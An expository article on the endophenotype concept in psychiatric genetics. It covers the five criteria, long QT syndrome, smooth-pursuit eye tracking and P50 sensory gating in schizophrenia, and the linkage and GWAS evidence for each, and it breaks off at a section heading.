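# Endophenotypes in psychiatric genetics and how the concept fared

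## What an endophenotype is and why psychiatry wanted one

An endophenotype is a heritable trait that is associated with a disorder, shares genetic influences with it, and can be detected only with a test. A phenotype is any observable characteristic of an organism, as opposed to its genotype, the DNA it carries. The prefix "endo" means internal. In schizophrenia research, the classic examples are how a person's eyes follow a moving dot and how much the brain reduces its response to the second of two clicks. Neither is a symptom, and both take laboratory equipment to detect.

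Psychiatric geneticists wanted such traits because searching directly for the genes behind diagnoses had largely failed. Twin and family studies had left little doubt that schizophrenia is heritable, since the identical twin of a patient is far more likely to develop it than a fraternal twin is. Yet when Gottesman and Gould (2003) wrote *The Endophenotype Concept in Psychiatry*, a great many genetic studies of psychiatric diagnoses had reliably identified hardly any genes. They put this down partly to the diagnoses. Psychiatrists define schizophrenia by what patients do and report, so two people with the same diagnosis may not have the same disease. They also argued that genes influence behaviour only indirectly, through a brain whose cells differ from one another and change with experience. They proposed looking instead for the genes behind simpler traits that genes affect more directly.

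### The genetics behind the problem

A variant, or SNP (single nucleotide polymorphism), is a single position in the genome at which people commonly differ. Its effect size is how much it changes a trait or a risk, and geneticists often give this as the share of the trait's variance that the variant explains. Heritability is the share explained by all genetic differences together. *Genome-wide association study of electrocardiographic and heart rate variability traits* (2007) gives a heritability of about 35 per cent for the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical cycle discussed below. This means that genetic differences account for about a third of the variation between people, not that a third of any one person's interval is genetic. The figure doesn't show how many genes are involved.

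Douglas Falconer's 1965 threshold model explains how a yes-or-no diagnosis can arise from inherited influences that mostly come in degrees. In the model, everyone has some liability to a disorder, an unobserved quantity that adds up many genetic and environmental contributions and follows a bell curve in the population. People whose liability passes a threshold fall ill. For a disorder that affects 1 per cent of people, the threshold lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Irving Gottesman and James Shields applied the model to schizophrenia in 1967. Importantly for endophenotypes, the model implies that a patient's healthy brother or sister will usually have more liability than the average person, but not enough to pass the threshold.

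Polygenicity is the number or proportion of variants that influence a trait. Mendelian diseases are at the low end, since a single gene causes each one. Later evidence, which Iacono (2018) summarized in *Endophenotypes in psychiatric disease*, showed that psychiatric disorders are near the high end, with thousands of variants contributing to liability.

In 2003 psychiatry had two main ways to look for genes. A linkage study follows families and asks whether a disease and a stretch of chromosome pass down together. Chromosomes swap segments when egg and sperm cells form, so only markers close to the responsible gene will stay with the disease from generation to generation. The result is a lod score, the base-10 logarithm of the odds that the two travel together:

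lod = log₁₀ [ likelihood of the family data if linked ÷ likelihood if unlinked ]

In the simplest case, if the marker and the disease gene are unlinked, each child has a one-in-two chance of inheriting them together. Ten children in a row in whom marker and disease stay together give odds of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1, in favor of linkage. This corresponds to a lod score of 3, the traditional threshold for declaring linkage. The method works well when one gene accounts for most of the disease risk in a family and poorly when dozens of genes contribute.

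A candidate-gene study starts from a biological hunch. The researcher picks one or a few variants, in a dopamine gene, for example, and checks whether patients carry them more often than other people, so the study's value depends on how good the hunch is. The genome-wide association study (GWAS), which tests variants across the whole genome without such a hunch, became practical a few years later. A GWAS amounts to about a million separate tests, so a result must have a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, the usual 0.05 divided by a million, to count as significant.

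### From grasshoppers to schizophrenia

The word "endophenotype" comes from insect biology. In 1966, John and Lewis argued that the geographical distribution of grasshoppers depended on a feature not visible in their outward form. They called it the endophenotype, "not the obvious and external but the microscopic and internal". Gottesman and Shields borrowed the term for their 1972 book on schizophrenia and twins, where it meant an internal phenotype that a "biochemical test or microscopic examination" could reveal.

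They ended the book hoping for an endophenotype, biological or behavioural, that would distinguish people with schizophrenia from people with other psychoses and would also appear in every identical twin of a patient, including the twins who had stayed well. Identical twins share their DNA, so a trait that closely reflects the genotype should be the same in both, whatever happens to each of them later. This second requirement is very hard to meet, because any trait that environment or chance affects even moderately will fail it.

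The idea then drew little attention for almost thirty years. Gottesman and Gould counted 16 entries for "endophenotype" in MEDLINE, the index of medical literature, before 2000, and 62 from 2000 to 2002. By then, brain scanners had become available and genetic studies of diagnoses had produced disappointing results. The idea spread quickly after their 2003 review, and in 2018 Iacono referred to thousands of studies.

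Researchers have used "intermediate phenotype", "biological marker" and "vulnerability marker" as synonyms for "endophenotype". Lenzenweger (2013) objected in *Thinking clearly about the endophenotype-intermediate phenotype-biomarker distinctions in developmental psychopathology research* that the terms are not interchangeable. A biomarker can be any objective measure of a biological process, including the effect of a treatment, and need not involve genes. Strictly, an intermediate phenotype is a trait through which genes act on the disorder.

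### The five criteria

Gottesman and Gould set out five criteria to keep the term from covering any abnormality a laboratory might find in patients. They adapted four from a 1986 proposal by Gershon and Goldin about genetic markers, and took the fifth from Leboyer and colleagues, who suggested it in 1998 for diseases with complex inheritance.

1. The trait is associated with the illness in the population. A case-control study, which measures patients and comparable healthy people, tests this. It disposes of traits such as eye colour that are heritable and irrelevant. It does not require the trait to be specific to one illness, which is a step back from what Gottesman and Shields had hoped for in 1972. A faint sound just before a loud one normally softens the startle, for example, and does so less in schizophrenia. The same weakness appears in obsessive-compulsive disorder and Huntington's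 disease, and Gottesman and Gould still thought it a promising candidate.

2. The trait is heritable. The usual design is the twin study. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, genes are the likely reason, and a simple estimate of heritability is twice the difference between the two correlations. Correlations of 0.60 and 0.35 would give 0.50. The criterion shuts out differences that come from, say, a difficult birth. Gottesman and Gould kept the name "biological marker" for differences without a genetic basis.

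3. The trait is largely independent of state: it is there whether or not the illness is active. Researchers check by testing patients during an episode and again in remission. This removes by-products of being acutely ill, such as sleeplessness or inattention during the test. Lasting damage from the illness would slip through, and so would the effects of medication that patients go on taking when they are well.

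4. Within families, trait and illness co-segregate, meaning that the relatives who have one tend to have the other. Family studies test this. The danger here is a coincidence between groups. Suppose a city contains two communities, and one of them happens to have both more schizophrenia and lower scores on some test. A case-control study will find an association even if nothing connects the two. Relatives share ancestry and usually much of their upbringing, so a comparison inside families is far less open to the problem.

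5. Unaffected relatives show the trait more often than the general population does. The design is again a family study, but this time the comparison is between patients' healthy relatives and unrelated controls. Since these relatives have had neither the illness nor its treatment, a raised rate among them cannot be a result of either. This closes the gap that testing in remission leaves open.

The last two criteria are compatible under the liability model, even though one requires the trait to distinguish ill relatives from well ones and the other requires it to appear in the well ones too. Patients should show the trait most, their healthy relatives less, and the general public least, because that is the order of their average liability. A shared household could produce the same gradient without any genetic effect, so the twin evidence is still necessary.

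These criteria have lasted. A review published in March 2026, *Schizophrenia endophenotypes*, still lists the same five.

### Fewer genes, larger effects

The main attraction of endophenotypes was the small number of genes expected to lie behind each one, although none of the five criteria concerns the number of genes. Gottesman and Gould argued, roughly, that a psychiatric diagnosis bundles together many processes, each with its own genes, so a trait that captures only one process should involve only some of those genes. With fewer genes involved, each should have a larger effect, and a study of ordinary size should be able to find it. In their diagram, the number of genes, the complexity of the phenotype and the difficulty of the genetic analysis all rise together along a single scale. They thought that, in the best case, the traits might even follow Mendel's rules.

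Ertekin-Taner (2011), in *Gene expression endophenotypes*, gives proximity as a second reason to expect larger effects. Many steps lie between a variant and a disorder, and other genes and the environment add noise at each one. A trait measured closer to the gene should have a higher ratio of genetic signal to noise. This could hold even if as many genes influenced the trait as the disorder, so the argument is separate from the one about bundles. Ertekin-Taner also mentions a practical advantage that doesn't depend on either argument. A quantitative trait can be measured in everyone, so healthy relatives add information to a study that would otherwise depend on who is ill.

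When more genes influence a trait, each tends to have a smaller effect, and a study needs more people to detect it. As a rough calculation, take a trait with a heritability of 50 per cent. If ten variants of equal effect are responsible, each explains 5 per cent of the variance, and a GWAS needs about 800 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting any particular one. If a thousand such variants are responsible, each explains 0.05 per cent, and the study needs about 80,000 people. A single laboratory might manage to test 800 people, but nobody in 2003 could have tested 80,000 if each had to sit in front of a machine.

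The heritability is the same in both cases, and so, potentially, is the trait's standing on every one of the five criteria. Imagine a trait that five thousand variants influence, each by a hair's breadth, and suppose that many of the same variants also raise liability to schizophrenia. Twin studies would find it heritable. Patients would differ from controls, in remission as well as in illness. It would run with the disorder in families, and healthy siblings would fall somewhere in between. It would be an excellent endophenotype and no help at all to a gene hunter with a few hundred subjects. All five criteria bear on the total genetic influence and what it is shared with; none bears on how many pieces it comes in. (Nor does any of them establish that the trait causes the illness as opposed to marking the risk of it.)

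The simpler genetics was an assumption added to the definition, and careful writers presented it as one. *Trends in Suicidology* (2006), on personality as an endophenotype for suicide, says the genetic architecture "is assumed to echo" the simplicity of the trait. Ertekin-Taner also calls this an assumption and adds that it may well be false. Gottesman and Gould had been cautious too. They wrote that an endophenotype would ideally come down to one gene, but "it is likely that many would have polygenic bases themselves". That single sentence proved more accurate than the simpler clues and more successful genetic analysis they promised in the abstract.

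### Long QT syndrome, the model case

Researchers still had good reason for optimism, because the strategy had already worked in other parts of medicine. Gottesman and Gould mention serum iron in hemochromatosis, a disease of iron overload, and intestinal polyps in an inherited form of colon cancer. Their most developed example is long QT syndrome.

The QT interval is the stretch of an electrocardiogram (ECG) that covers the discharge and recharging of the heart's main chambers. In long QT syndrome this interval is too long, and the heart can slip into a chaotic rhythm, often during exercise or strong emotion. The person then faints or dies suddenly. Fainting is a poor guide for a geneticist tracing the disease through a family, because some carriers of the mutation never faint and many people without it do.

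Vincent and colleagues measured the problem in a 1992 study, which *LONG QT SYNDROME 1; LQT1* summarises in OMIM, an online catalogue of human genes and genetic disorders. They examined 199 members of affected families, using DNA markers to work out who carried the mutation. Of the 83 carriers, 52 had fainted at some time, so a search by symptoms would have counted the other 31 as healthy. The QT interval, corrected for heart rate, averaged 0.49 seconds in carriers and 0.42 in non-carriers. That difference is very large for one gene, at more than three quarters of the full range among non-carriers (0.38 to 0.47).

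The ECG was also an imperfect guide. A cut-off of 0.44 seconds put 22 of the 199 people, or 11 per cent, in the wrong group, and Vincent and colleagues advised doctors to rely on DNA where they could. But unlike fainting, the interval clearly separated carriers from non-carriers at the extremes. Everyone with an interval above 0.47 seconds carried the mutation, and nobody with one below 0.41 did. A linkage study can therefore use relatives at the extremes and leave out the uncertain cases in between.

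Classification errors greatly weaken the evidence for linkage, because a carrier mistaken for healthy looks like a case in which the gene and marker were inherited separately. In the example of ten children above, one such error lowers the lod score from 3.0 to about 1.6, which reduces the odds in favor of linkage from 1,000 to 1 to about 40 to 1.

Keating and colleagues used the ECG as their phenotype and found in 1991 that the syndrome was inherited along with a marker on the short arm of chromosome 11, in a family with an estimated 400 or more affected members. Six further families gave a lod score of 5.25, or odds of nearly 180,000 to 1 in favour of linkage. The marker lay in a gene called HRAS, which seemed a plausible cause because its protein resembles others that regulate the heart's ion channels. But sequencing found no mutation in HRAS, and later mapping placed the responsible gene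 elsewhere in the same region.

More than one gene was involved. Curran, Atkinson and colleagues (1993), in *Locus heterogeneity of autosomal dominant long QT syndrome*, tested two more families and got lod scores of −2.64 and −5.54 for the same region, which is strong evidence against linkage. In 1994, studies of other families found linkage to chromosome 7, with a lod score of 19.41, and to chromosome 3. Researchers identified the genes KCNQ1, KCNH2 and SCN5A in 1995 and 1996. Schwartz and Crotti (2025), in *Long QT Syndrome*, attribute about 90 per cent of cases to these three, while *Cardiac Channelopathies and Sudden Death* (2017) puts the figure at about 75 per cent. KCNQ1 and KCNH2 encode channels that let potassium out of heart cells, and this current recharges the cells after each beat. Mutations weaken the current, so recharging takes longer, the QT interval lengthens, and the rhythm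 becomes unstable.

Despite this success, the QT interval is genetically complex. Young, Lahrouchi and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic analyses of the electrocardiographic QT interval and its components*, ran a GWAS of the interval in more than 250,000 people and found 177 locations in the genome that influence it. The variants they identified in people of European ancestry together explained 14.6 per cent of the variance, an average of less than a tenth of a per cent per location. Common variants also play some part in the syndrome. *The Utility of Genome-Wide Association Studies in Inherited Arrhythmias and Cardiomyopathies* (2025) cites a comparison of 1,656 patients with 9,890 controls that found a robust genetic overlap between the syndrome and the ordinary QT interval.

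Long QT syndrome was such a favourable case because of its mutations. They are rare, and a family usually has just one. Each child of a carrier has about an even chance of inheriting it, and it lengthens the QT interval so much that the hundred-odd small influences on the interval hardly matter. The ECG let researchers see who had the mutation, but the genetics were already simple.

In 2003, no one knew whether schizophrenia had anything similar. Gottesman and Gould's candidates included eye tracking, the response to paired clicks (known as P50 suppression) and working memory, and for each they cited at least one chromosomal region that seemed to be involved. They conceded that few of the candidates proposed in psychiatry met all five criteria.

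## Eye-tracking deficits in schizophrenia

Eye tracking had the longest history of the candidates that Gottesman and Gould discussed. In the test, which takes a few minutes, a person tries to keep looking at a dot as it moves smoothly from side to side across a screen. Most people follow it smoothly, but many people with schizophrenia lag behind and catch up in small jumps, as do some of their healthy relatives.

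### How the eye follows a moving dot

*Eye Tracking Dysfunction in Schizophrenia* (Levy, Sereno and colleagues, 2010) describes two ways the eye keeps a target in view. Smooth pursuit is a slow movement, below about 100 degrees per second, that keeps a small moving target on the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. A saccade is a jump, at up to 900 degrees per second, that brings a new target onto the fovea. Pursuit begins about 100 milliseconds after a target starts to move. Signals from the retina take roughly another 100 milliseconds to reach the brainstem, so in this first phase, called initiation, the eye's speed depends on an initial estimate of the target's speed. In the next phase, called maintenance, the brain can correct its errors and also learns to predict where the target will go.

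The usual measure of maintenance is gain, the speed of the eye divided by the speed of the dot. When gain is below 1, the eye falls behind and needs a catch-up saccade. In a large sample discussed below, gain averaged 0.93 in healthy people and 0.86 in patients with psychosis. If the dot moved at 18.7 degrees per second, an eye with the first gain would fall behind by 1.3 degrees every second, and an eye with the second by 2.6. Other saccades create errors. In an anticipatory saccade, the eye jumps more than about 4 degrees ahead of the dot and then moves too slowly for a while.

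Early researchers mostly used global scores. They laid the trace of the eye's position over the trace of the dot's and judged the match normal or abnormal, or they calculated the typical distance between the two. These scores detect bad tracking of any kind but, unlike gain and saccade counts, can't distinguish slow pursuit from badly timed saccades.

### From "praecox pursuit" to Holzman

In 1908 the psychiatrist Allen Diefendorf and the psychologist Raymond Dodge published the first study of eye movements in psychiatric patients, which they recorded with a photographic method Dodge had developed. They chose simple tasks that everyone practises all day, so that chronically ill patients would not fail because the test was strange or difficult. They compared healthy people with patients who had dementia praecox (the old name for schizophrenia), manic-depressive psychosis, or organic conditions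 such as epilepsy. Poor pursuit of a moving target was so closely associated with dementia praecox that they named it "praecox pursuit".

Only two groups followed up this finding in the next six decades. Both confirmed the poor pursuit but doubted that it was specific to schizophrenia or lasting, because manic-depressive patients tracked badly during episodes and normally in remission. This pattern was misleading because doctors gave agitated patients barbiturates, which researchers later found to impair pursuit, and stopped the drugs when the patients recovered.

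Philip Holzman and colleagues rediscovered the deficit by accident in the early 1970s. They were testing the vestibular system, which controls balance and which researchers then thought was underactive in schizophrenia. The vestibular reflexes were normal, but pursuit was poor in the patients and in many of their healthy first-degree relatives (parents, siblings and children). Within twenty years other researchers had published more than 80 replications in patients.

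In papers of 1977 and 1980, Holzman's group then studied twin pairs in which only one twin had schizophrenia. Matthysse and Holzman (1987), in *Genetic latent structure models*, report that identical twins almost always agreed in whether they tracked badly, while fraternal twins agreed a little under half the time, which seemed to show strong genetic control. Later estimates are lower. Kikuchi, Miura and colleagues (2018), in *Genome-wide Association Analysis of Eye Movement Dysfunction in Schizophrenia*, cite heritabilities of 0.4 to 0.6 from families with schizophrenia, though one measure, gain while the dot is briefly hidden, reached 0.9. Pursuit meets the heritability criterion on both the earlier and later evidence.

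### How many patients track badly?

Gottesman and Gould reported abnormal tracking in 40 to 80 per cent of patients, 25 to 45 per cent of first-degree relatives and under 10 per cent of healthy people. The liability model predicts this order, but the ranges are very wide, with the highest figure for patients twice the lowest.

Much of the spread probably comes from the scoring. Pursuit performance varies continuously, so the share of "abnormal" trackers depends on where a researcher draws the line and on how well the score separates the groups. A 2008 meta-analysis by O'Driscoll and Callahan, summarised by Levy and colleagues, pooled 59 studies with 2,107 patients and 1,965 controls. Patients and controls differed by 1.55 standard deviations when raters judged the recordings by eye, but by only 0.87 on maintenance gain. If scores follow bell curves of equal width and the line is set so that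 10 per cent of healthy people count as abnormal, 61 per cent of patients would count as abnormal by the first method and 34 per cent by the second. The choice of scoring method could therefore shift the figure for the same patients by 27 points, about two-thirds of the width of the published range.

Rough global ratings outperform precise measurements. Levy and colleagues suggest that this is because a global score adds up several faults, and different patients have different ones. Global ratings also draw on more of the recording than some specific measures do, which makes them more reliable.

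Recent large samples give smaller differences. *Evidence from comprehensive independent validation studies for smooth pursuit dysfunction* (Meyhoefer, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) used data from B-SNIP, a consortium that studies several psychotic disorders together. The 265 patients with schizophrenia had an average gain of 0.84, against 0.93 in 305 controls, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. In a second sample the gap was about 0.8. Meyhoefer and colleagues also trained a classifier on pursuit measures to tell patients with any psychosis from controls. It correctly identified 53 per cent of the patients and 75 per cent of the controls, an average of 64 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was 65 per cent in the second sample, of 727 patients and 292 controls. Kikuchi's group cites earlier studies that used various eye movement tests and reached accuracies of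 80 to 90 per cent.

The trait is associated with the illness, as the first criterion requires, but little can be inferred from it about any one person. It is also not specific to schizophrenia. In the first B-SNIP sample, patients with bipolar disorder and a history of psychotic symptoms averaged 0.86, not much better than the patients with schizophrenia.

### Drugs, remission and relatives

After the barbiturate episode, researchers had good reason to worry about medication. The most useful evidence comes from patients at the start of their illness. *Schizophrenia and Orthoptic Conditions* summarises a study in which Hutton and colleagues tested 67 first-episode patients, 20 of whom had never taken an antipsychotic. The treated and untreated patients had similar gain, and both the first-episode group and a chronic group did worse than controls. Among the chronic patients, however, those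 on antipsychotics tracked worse than those off them. Long treatment may add to the deficit, or the patients who stay on the drugs may be more severely ill. Lithium, a common treatment for bipolar disorder, also disturbs pursuit, which makes older comparisons between the two illnesses harder to interpret.

Age is another confounder because pursuit changes markedly over adult life, so patients and controls must be of similar age. Still, pursuit satisfies the third criterion reasonably well. *Markers of vulnerability in schizophrenia* reports the deficit in remission as well as in acute illness, and it is fairly stable in people tested more than once.

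Studies of healthy relatives avoid the problem of medication. Calkins, Iacono and Ones (2008) pooled these studies in *Eye movement dysfunction in first-degree relatives of patients with schizophrenia* and found the largest deficits on much the same measures as in patients: global scores, maintenance gain and anticipatory saccades. The relatives' deficits were smaller than those of patients, as the liability model predicts, and their presence supports the fifth criterion. However, *Genome-wide association studies of smooth pursuit and antisaccade eye movements* (Lencer, Mills and colleagues, 2017) reported that relatives in the B-SNIP families had trouble initiating pursuit, but that poor maintenance was mostly confined to the patients. Most earlier genetic studies had used maintenance.

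Smooth-pursuit eye tracking fits the fourth criterion poorly, which is that the trait and the illness run together within families. In 5 of Holzman's 30 fraternal pairs, the twin with schizophrenia tracked well and the healthy twin tracked badly.

### A single gene for two outcomes

Matthysse and Holzman reasoned that schizophrenia could not have caused the bad tracking in these pairs, because the healthy twin tracked badly while the twin with schizophrenia did not. They proposed that families transmit a latent trait, perhaps a disease process in the brain, rather than transmitting bad tracking or schizophrenia directly. This trait can affect the pursuit system, the systems involved in schizophrenia, or both. It affects the pursuit system more often, which is why bad tracking is more common than schizophrenia. Other diseases also produce signs that look unrelated. Neurofibromatosis, for example,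 causes both brown patches on the skin and tumours beneath it.

The latent trait appealed to geneticists because it might follow Mendel's rules even though its two effects, schizophrenia and eye-tracking dysfunction, did not. Holzman, Kringlen and colleagues studied the children of twins and reached the conclusion in their title, *A Single Dominant Gene Can Account for Eye Tracking Dysfunctions and Schizophrenia* (1988). In *Smooth pursuit ocular motor dysfunction in schizophrenia* (1992), Grove and colleagues applied segregation analysis to 146 relatives of 65 patients. This method compares the pattern of a trait in families with the patterns that different kinds of inheritance would produce. In their best-fitting model, one major gene explained about two-thirds of the variance in tracking, and many smaller genetic influences also contributed.

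The argument from the twins is weaker than it looks. Matthysse and Holzman put the rate of bad tracking at about two-thirds of patients and half of first-degree relatives. If one twin's tracking had no connection with the other's, a patient who tracked well would have a twin who tracked badly in one-third times one-half of pairs, or five pairs in 30. That leaves only the question of why relatives as a group track worse than the public, which a polygenic model can also explain. If some of the variants behind bad tracking also raise liability to schizophrenia, and others don't, siblings will inherit different mixtures and often differ in one trait but not the other. Segregation analysis has a separate weakness. It infers the gene from the distribution of scores without looking at DNA, and a skewed distribution can be mistaken for the effect of a major gene.

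But a linkage study could test the single-gene proposal directly.

### The signal on chromosome 6

In *Eye tracking dysfunction is a putative phenotypic susceptibility* (1996), Arolt and colleagues report on 16 markers in a region of the short arm of chromosome 6 (6p21–23), where scans for schizophrenia genes had already produced hints of linkage. They classed each person's gain as normal or abnormal. Two markers gave lod scores of 3.51 and 3.44, and an analysis of several markers together gave 4.02, or odds of about 10,000 to 1 in favor of linkage. They found no significant linkage for schizophrenia itself. Supporters of endophenotypes had hoped that studying a trait would reveal locations missed by studying the diagnosis, as happened here.

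The odds overstate the evidence somewhat, because 4.02 was the best result after trying five models of inheritance. Seven years later, Gottesman and Gould still described the finding as requiring replication. By then Arolt's group had repeated the analysis with more markers and got a similar result, but in a slightly enlarged version of the same sample. The independent support that Levy and colleagues cite is a lod score of 2.05 at a nearby marker, well below the usual threshold of 3. It came from an analysis that combined tracking and schizophrenia, following Holzman's model. In 2017 Lencer, who had worked on the repeat analysis, and colleagues wrote that the early genetic findings still lacked confirmation.

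Candidate-gene studies did no better. Three groups tested whether pursuit was associated with COMT, a gene involved in breaking down dopamine. One linked a particular genotype to better gain in male patients, another linked the same genotype to better performance in controls but worse performance in patients, and the third found no association.

### Genome-wide searches

Lencer and colleagues carried out the first sizeable GWAS of pursuit, in 849 B-SNIP participants: 591 patients with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or psychotic bipolar disorder, and 258 controls. They tested about 4.4 million variants for association with the eye's acceleration in the first 100 milliseconds of pursuit, maintenance gain, and errors on the antisaccade task, in which a person has to look away from a target that suddenly appears. They set a significance threshold of 1 × 10⁻⁸, which is stricter than usual.

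No variant met the stricter significance threshold for maintenance gain, the measure behind the chromosome 6 claim. The strongest signal, in the gene SH3GL2 on chromosome 9, had a p-value of 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, which would have met the ordinary threshold. Antisaccade errors had one significant association, which was outside any gene and found only in participants of African ancestry. Initial acceleration had a stronger association, with a p-value of 7.8 × 10⁻¹¹ for a variant in IPO8, a gene whose protein helps carry other proteins into the cell nucleus.

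The IPO8 result is open to doubt because the variant is uncommon and geneticists have seen it only in people of African ancestry, of whom the sample included 300. At 1 per cent, the minimum frequency that Lencer's group accepted, a variant would appear in about six copies among 300 people. In these participants, the IPO8 variant on chromosome 12 and another hit on chromosome 5 had identical p-values, 1.61 × 10⁻¹⁰, and their p-values matched again when the analysis covered patients alone. Variants on different chromosomes are inherited independently, so the most likely explanation is that the same few people happened to carry both. If so, a few people with unusual eye tracking produced both hits. Lencer and colleagues call for replication of these low-frequency findings.

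One weaker signal fell within the old linkage region, near the gene NRSN1. But it was for initial acceleration, and again only in the participants of African ancestry, so it's poor support for a linkage with gain.

Kikuchi and colleagues ran a GWAS in Osaka on 60 patients and 166 controls, who followed the dot along a more complicated path. Among the patients, they found significant variants for pursuit in three regions, on chromosomes 1, 7 and 20. None was among the B-SNIP hits. In a sample of 60, a variant has to account for roughly 40 per cent of the variation in pursuit to reach genome-wide significance (p < 5 × 10⁻⁸), so any variant that does is very likely to be a false positive or to have a much smaller effect than estimated.

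Research on pursuit eye movements has therefore not led to a confirmed gene for either pursuit or schizophrenia. The B-SNIP study had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a variant that explains 5 per cent of the variance, but almost no chance of detecting one that explains 0.5 per cent. It could easily have missed small effects, but its results are much harder to reconcile with a common variant that explains two-thirds of the variance, as in Grove's model. The study could also have missed a rare mutation, or different mutations in different families.

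Polygenic scores provide another test, one that doesn't depend on finding individual variants. In *Polygenic risk scores for schizophrenia are associated with oculomotor endophenotypes*, Coors, Imtiaz and colleagues (2023) used the results of a large schizophrenia GWAS to score 2,956 adults in Bonn, none of whom had been diagnosed with psychosis. Each person's score added up their risk variants, weighted by effect. If pursuit and schizophrenia share genes, people with higher scores should track slightly worse. They made no more saccades during pursuit than people with lower scores, and in two of the five versions of the score their gain was slightly better, though Coors and colleagues think this may be a false positive. Antisaccade errors did rise with genetic risk in three versions, but no score explained more than 0.22 per cent of the variance in any eye movement measure. Current scores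 capture only a fraction of the inherited risk, so a weak association would be unsurprising. But pursuit showed no consistent association in the expected direction, and the evidence that it shares genes with schizophrenia still comes mainly from family studies.

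## P50 sensory gating, the CHRNA7 gene and the drugs aimed at it

P50 sensory gating is the reduced brain response to the second of two clicks. The case that it led researchers to a gene was stronger than the case for eye tracking. In 1997 a linkage study traced poor gating to a stretch of chromosome 15 that contains the gene CHRNA7. Animal experiments had already suggested that the receptor this gene encodes controls gating, and several companies later developed drugs that act on the receptor.

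### The paired-click test

The P50 test grew out of an old hypothesis that people with schizophrenia take in too much of what they see and hear because their neurons fail to inhibit it. Freedman, Ross and Adler, in *Physiological Indicators of the Schizophrenia Phenotype*, trace the method to the physiologist John Eccles. He stimulated a nerve pathway in animals twice in quick succession and found that the neurons responded less the second time.

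In the human version, a person with electrodes on the scalp hears a click and then, 500 milliseconds later, an identical one. About 50 milliseconds after each click, the electrode at the top of the head picks up a small positive wave, the P50. The wave is tiny compared with the brain's other electrical activity, so researchers average the recordings from many pairs of clicks. Then they divide the height of the second wave by the height of the first:

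P50 ratio = response to second click ÷ response to first click

They chose the P50 over later and larger waves because paying attention, or failing to, affects it little.

*P50 Event-related potential* (2020), a summary of meta-analyses by Neuroscience Research Australia (NeuRA), reports average ratios from a review of 84 studies. The wave after the second click was on average 39 per cent as large as the wave after the first in healthy people, and 80 per cent as large in patients with schizophrenia. Most of this difference comes from the second wave. In a 2011 meta-analysis that NeuRA summarises, the patients' first wave was 0.19 standard deviations smaller than the controls' and their second was 0.65 larger.

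### How large is the deficit?

Freedman and colleagues found poor gating in about 90 per cent of patients, but pooled results are more modest. Meta-analyses in 2004, 2007 and 2011 put the difference between patients and controls at 1.56, 1.28 and 0.93 standard deviations, and the last showed signs of publication bias. The 2007 figure fell to 0.85 without one heavily represented research group. If the cut-off is set so that 10 per cent of healthy people fail, as above for eye tracking, a difference of 0.93 would mean that 36 per cent of patients fail, about the same as for pursuit gain. A failure rate of 90 per cent would require a difference of about 2.6.

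Wang, Zartaloudi and colleagues (2022), in *Neurophysiology in psychosis*, report a far larger Cohen's d of 10.30 for schizophrenia, citing a 2020 meta-analysis by Atagün and colleagues. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Two groups ten standard deviations apart would not overlap, so a single recording would diagnose schizophrenia without error.

The 10.30 is almost certainly a z value, which is a difference divided by its standard error and so grows with the number of people studied. NeuRA's *P50* (2021) gives the bipolar disorder result from the same meta-analysis as d = 4.51, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12.71 to 32.44, which is impossible because an estimate must lie within its own interval. The 4.51 also appears to be a z value, since the interval's midpoint of 22.6 divided by its implied standard error of 5.0 gives 4.5. The ratio was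 presumably about 23 percentage points higher in bipolar patients than in controls. The 2011 estimate of 0.93 is a safer guide to the size of the deficit in schizophrenia.

### Reliability, relatives and other criteria

*Genetic Determinants of Gating Functions* (Rovný, Besterciová and Riečanský, 2020) describes the test-retest reliability of gating as high, but cites heritability estimates ranging from 10 to 68 per cent. Identical twins should not resemble each other more closely than one person's two test results do, so a heritability of 68 per cent requires a retest correlation of at least about 0.68 in the laboratory that found it. An estimate of 10 per cent could come from noisy recordings. The P50 ratio is especially sensitive to noise because both waves are small. An error of half a microvolt in the second wave shifts the ratio by 10 percentage points if the first wave measures 5 microvolts,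 and by 25 points if it measures 2. The electronic filters a laboratory uses also change the result.

In schizophrenia, the gating deficit is fairly stable across clinical states. Freedman and colleagues report it both in acutely psychotic patients off medication and in stable patients on the older antipsychotics. Six Chinese studies in NeuRA's summary found no change in gating after 4 to 12 weeks of treatment. However, gating improved in patients who did well on clozapine, and some larger comparisons find better gating in medicated patients. In mania, by contrast, gating is poor during the episode and returns to normal afterwards.

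The Denver group found the deficit in about half of patients' first-degree relatives. *Inhibition of the P50 cerebral evoked response*, a study at several American sites, reported a deficit like the patients' in nearly 40 per cent of 429 relatives. Both figures fit the fifth criterion for an endophenotype. The pooled estimates are less reliable. NeuRA gives a difference of 0.85 standard deviations between relatives and controls, from six studies, but it prints the same numbers for the patients in the reduced 2007 analysis, so one set may be a copying error. Wang and colleagues give a d of 2.26 for relatives from the 2020 meta-analysis. If this is another z value, the difference was only just significant (p about 0.02).

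Poor gating has little relation to how severe a patient's symptoms are. *P50, N100, and P200 Auditory Sensory Gating Deficits in Schizophrenia Patients*, which compared 104 patients with 102 controls, found no correlation between gating and either positive symptoms, such as hallucinations, or negative ones, such as social withdrawal. The few studies Wang and colleagues reviewed found correlations with attention. This is one reason the drug trials described below mostly measured cognition.

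### The case for the alpha-7 receptor

Before the linkage study, Robert Freedman's group in Denver suspected that the alpha-7 nicotinic receptor was involved in gating. In rats, a wave similar to the P50 arises in the hippocampus. There, acetylcholine activates alpha-7 receptors on inhibitory neurons, which then release the transmitter GABA. The GABA reduces the release of glutamate onto the hippocampus's main cells, so these cells respond less to the next sound. Freedman and colleagues describe experiments in which alpha-bungarotoxin, a snake toxin that blocks alpha-7 receptors, impaired gating in rats, while drugs that blocked other types of acetylcholine receptor did not.

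Nicotine activates the same receptor. Nicotine gum improved gating in relatives of patients who had the deficit, and cigarettes improved it in patients. Both effects were brief, as expected, because the receptor stops responding soon after it is activated. Many people with schizophrenia smoke heavily, and Freedman's group suggested that they might be treating their own gating deficit. Postmortem brain tissue from patients contained fewer of the receptors. Lee and Hung (2022), in *Physiologic Functions and Therapeutic Applications of α7 Nicotinic Acetylcholine Receptor*, cite a reduction of about half in the hippocampus.

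CHRNA7 carries the instructions for the alpha-7 subunit, a protein of which five copies join to make one receptor.

### Nine families and a lod score of 5.3

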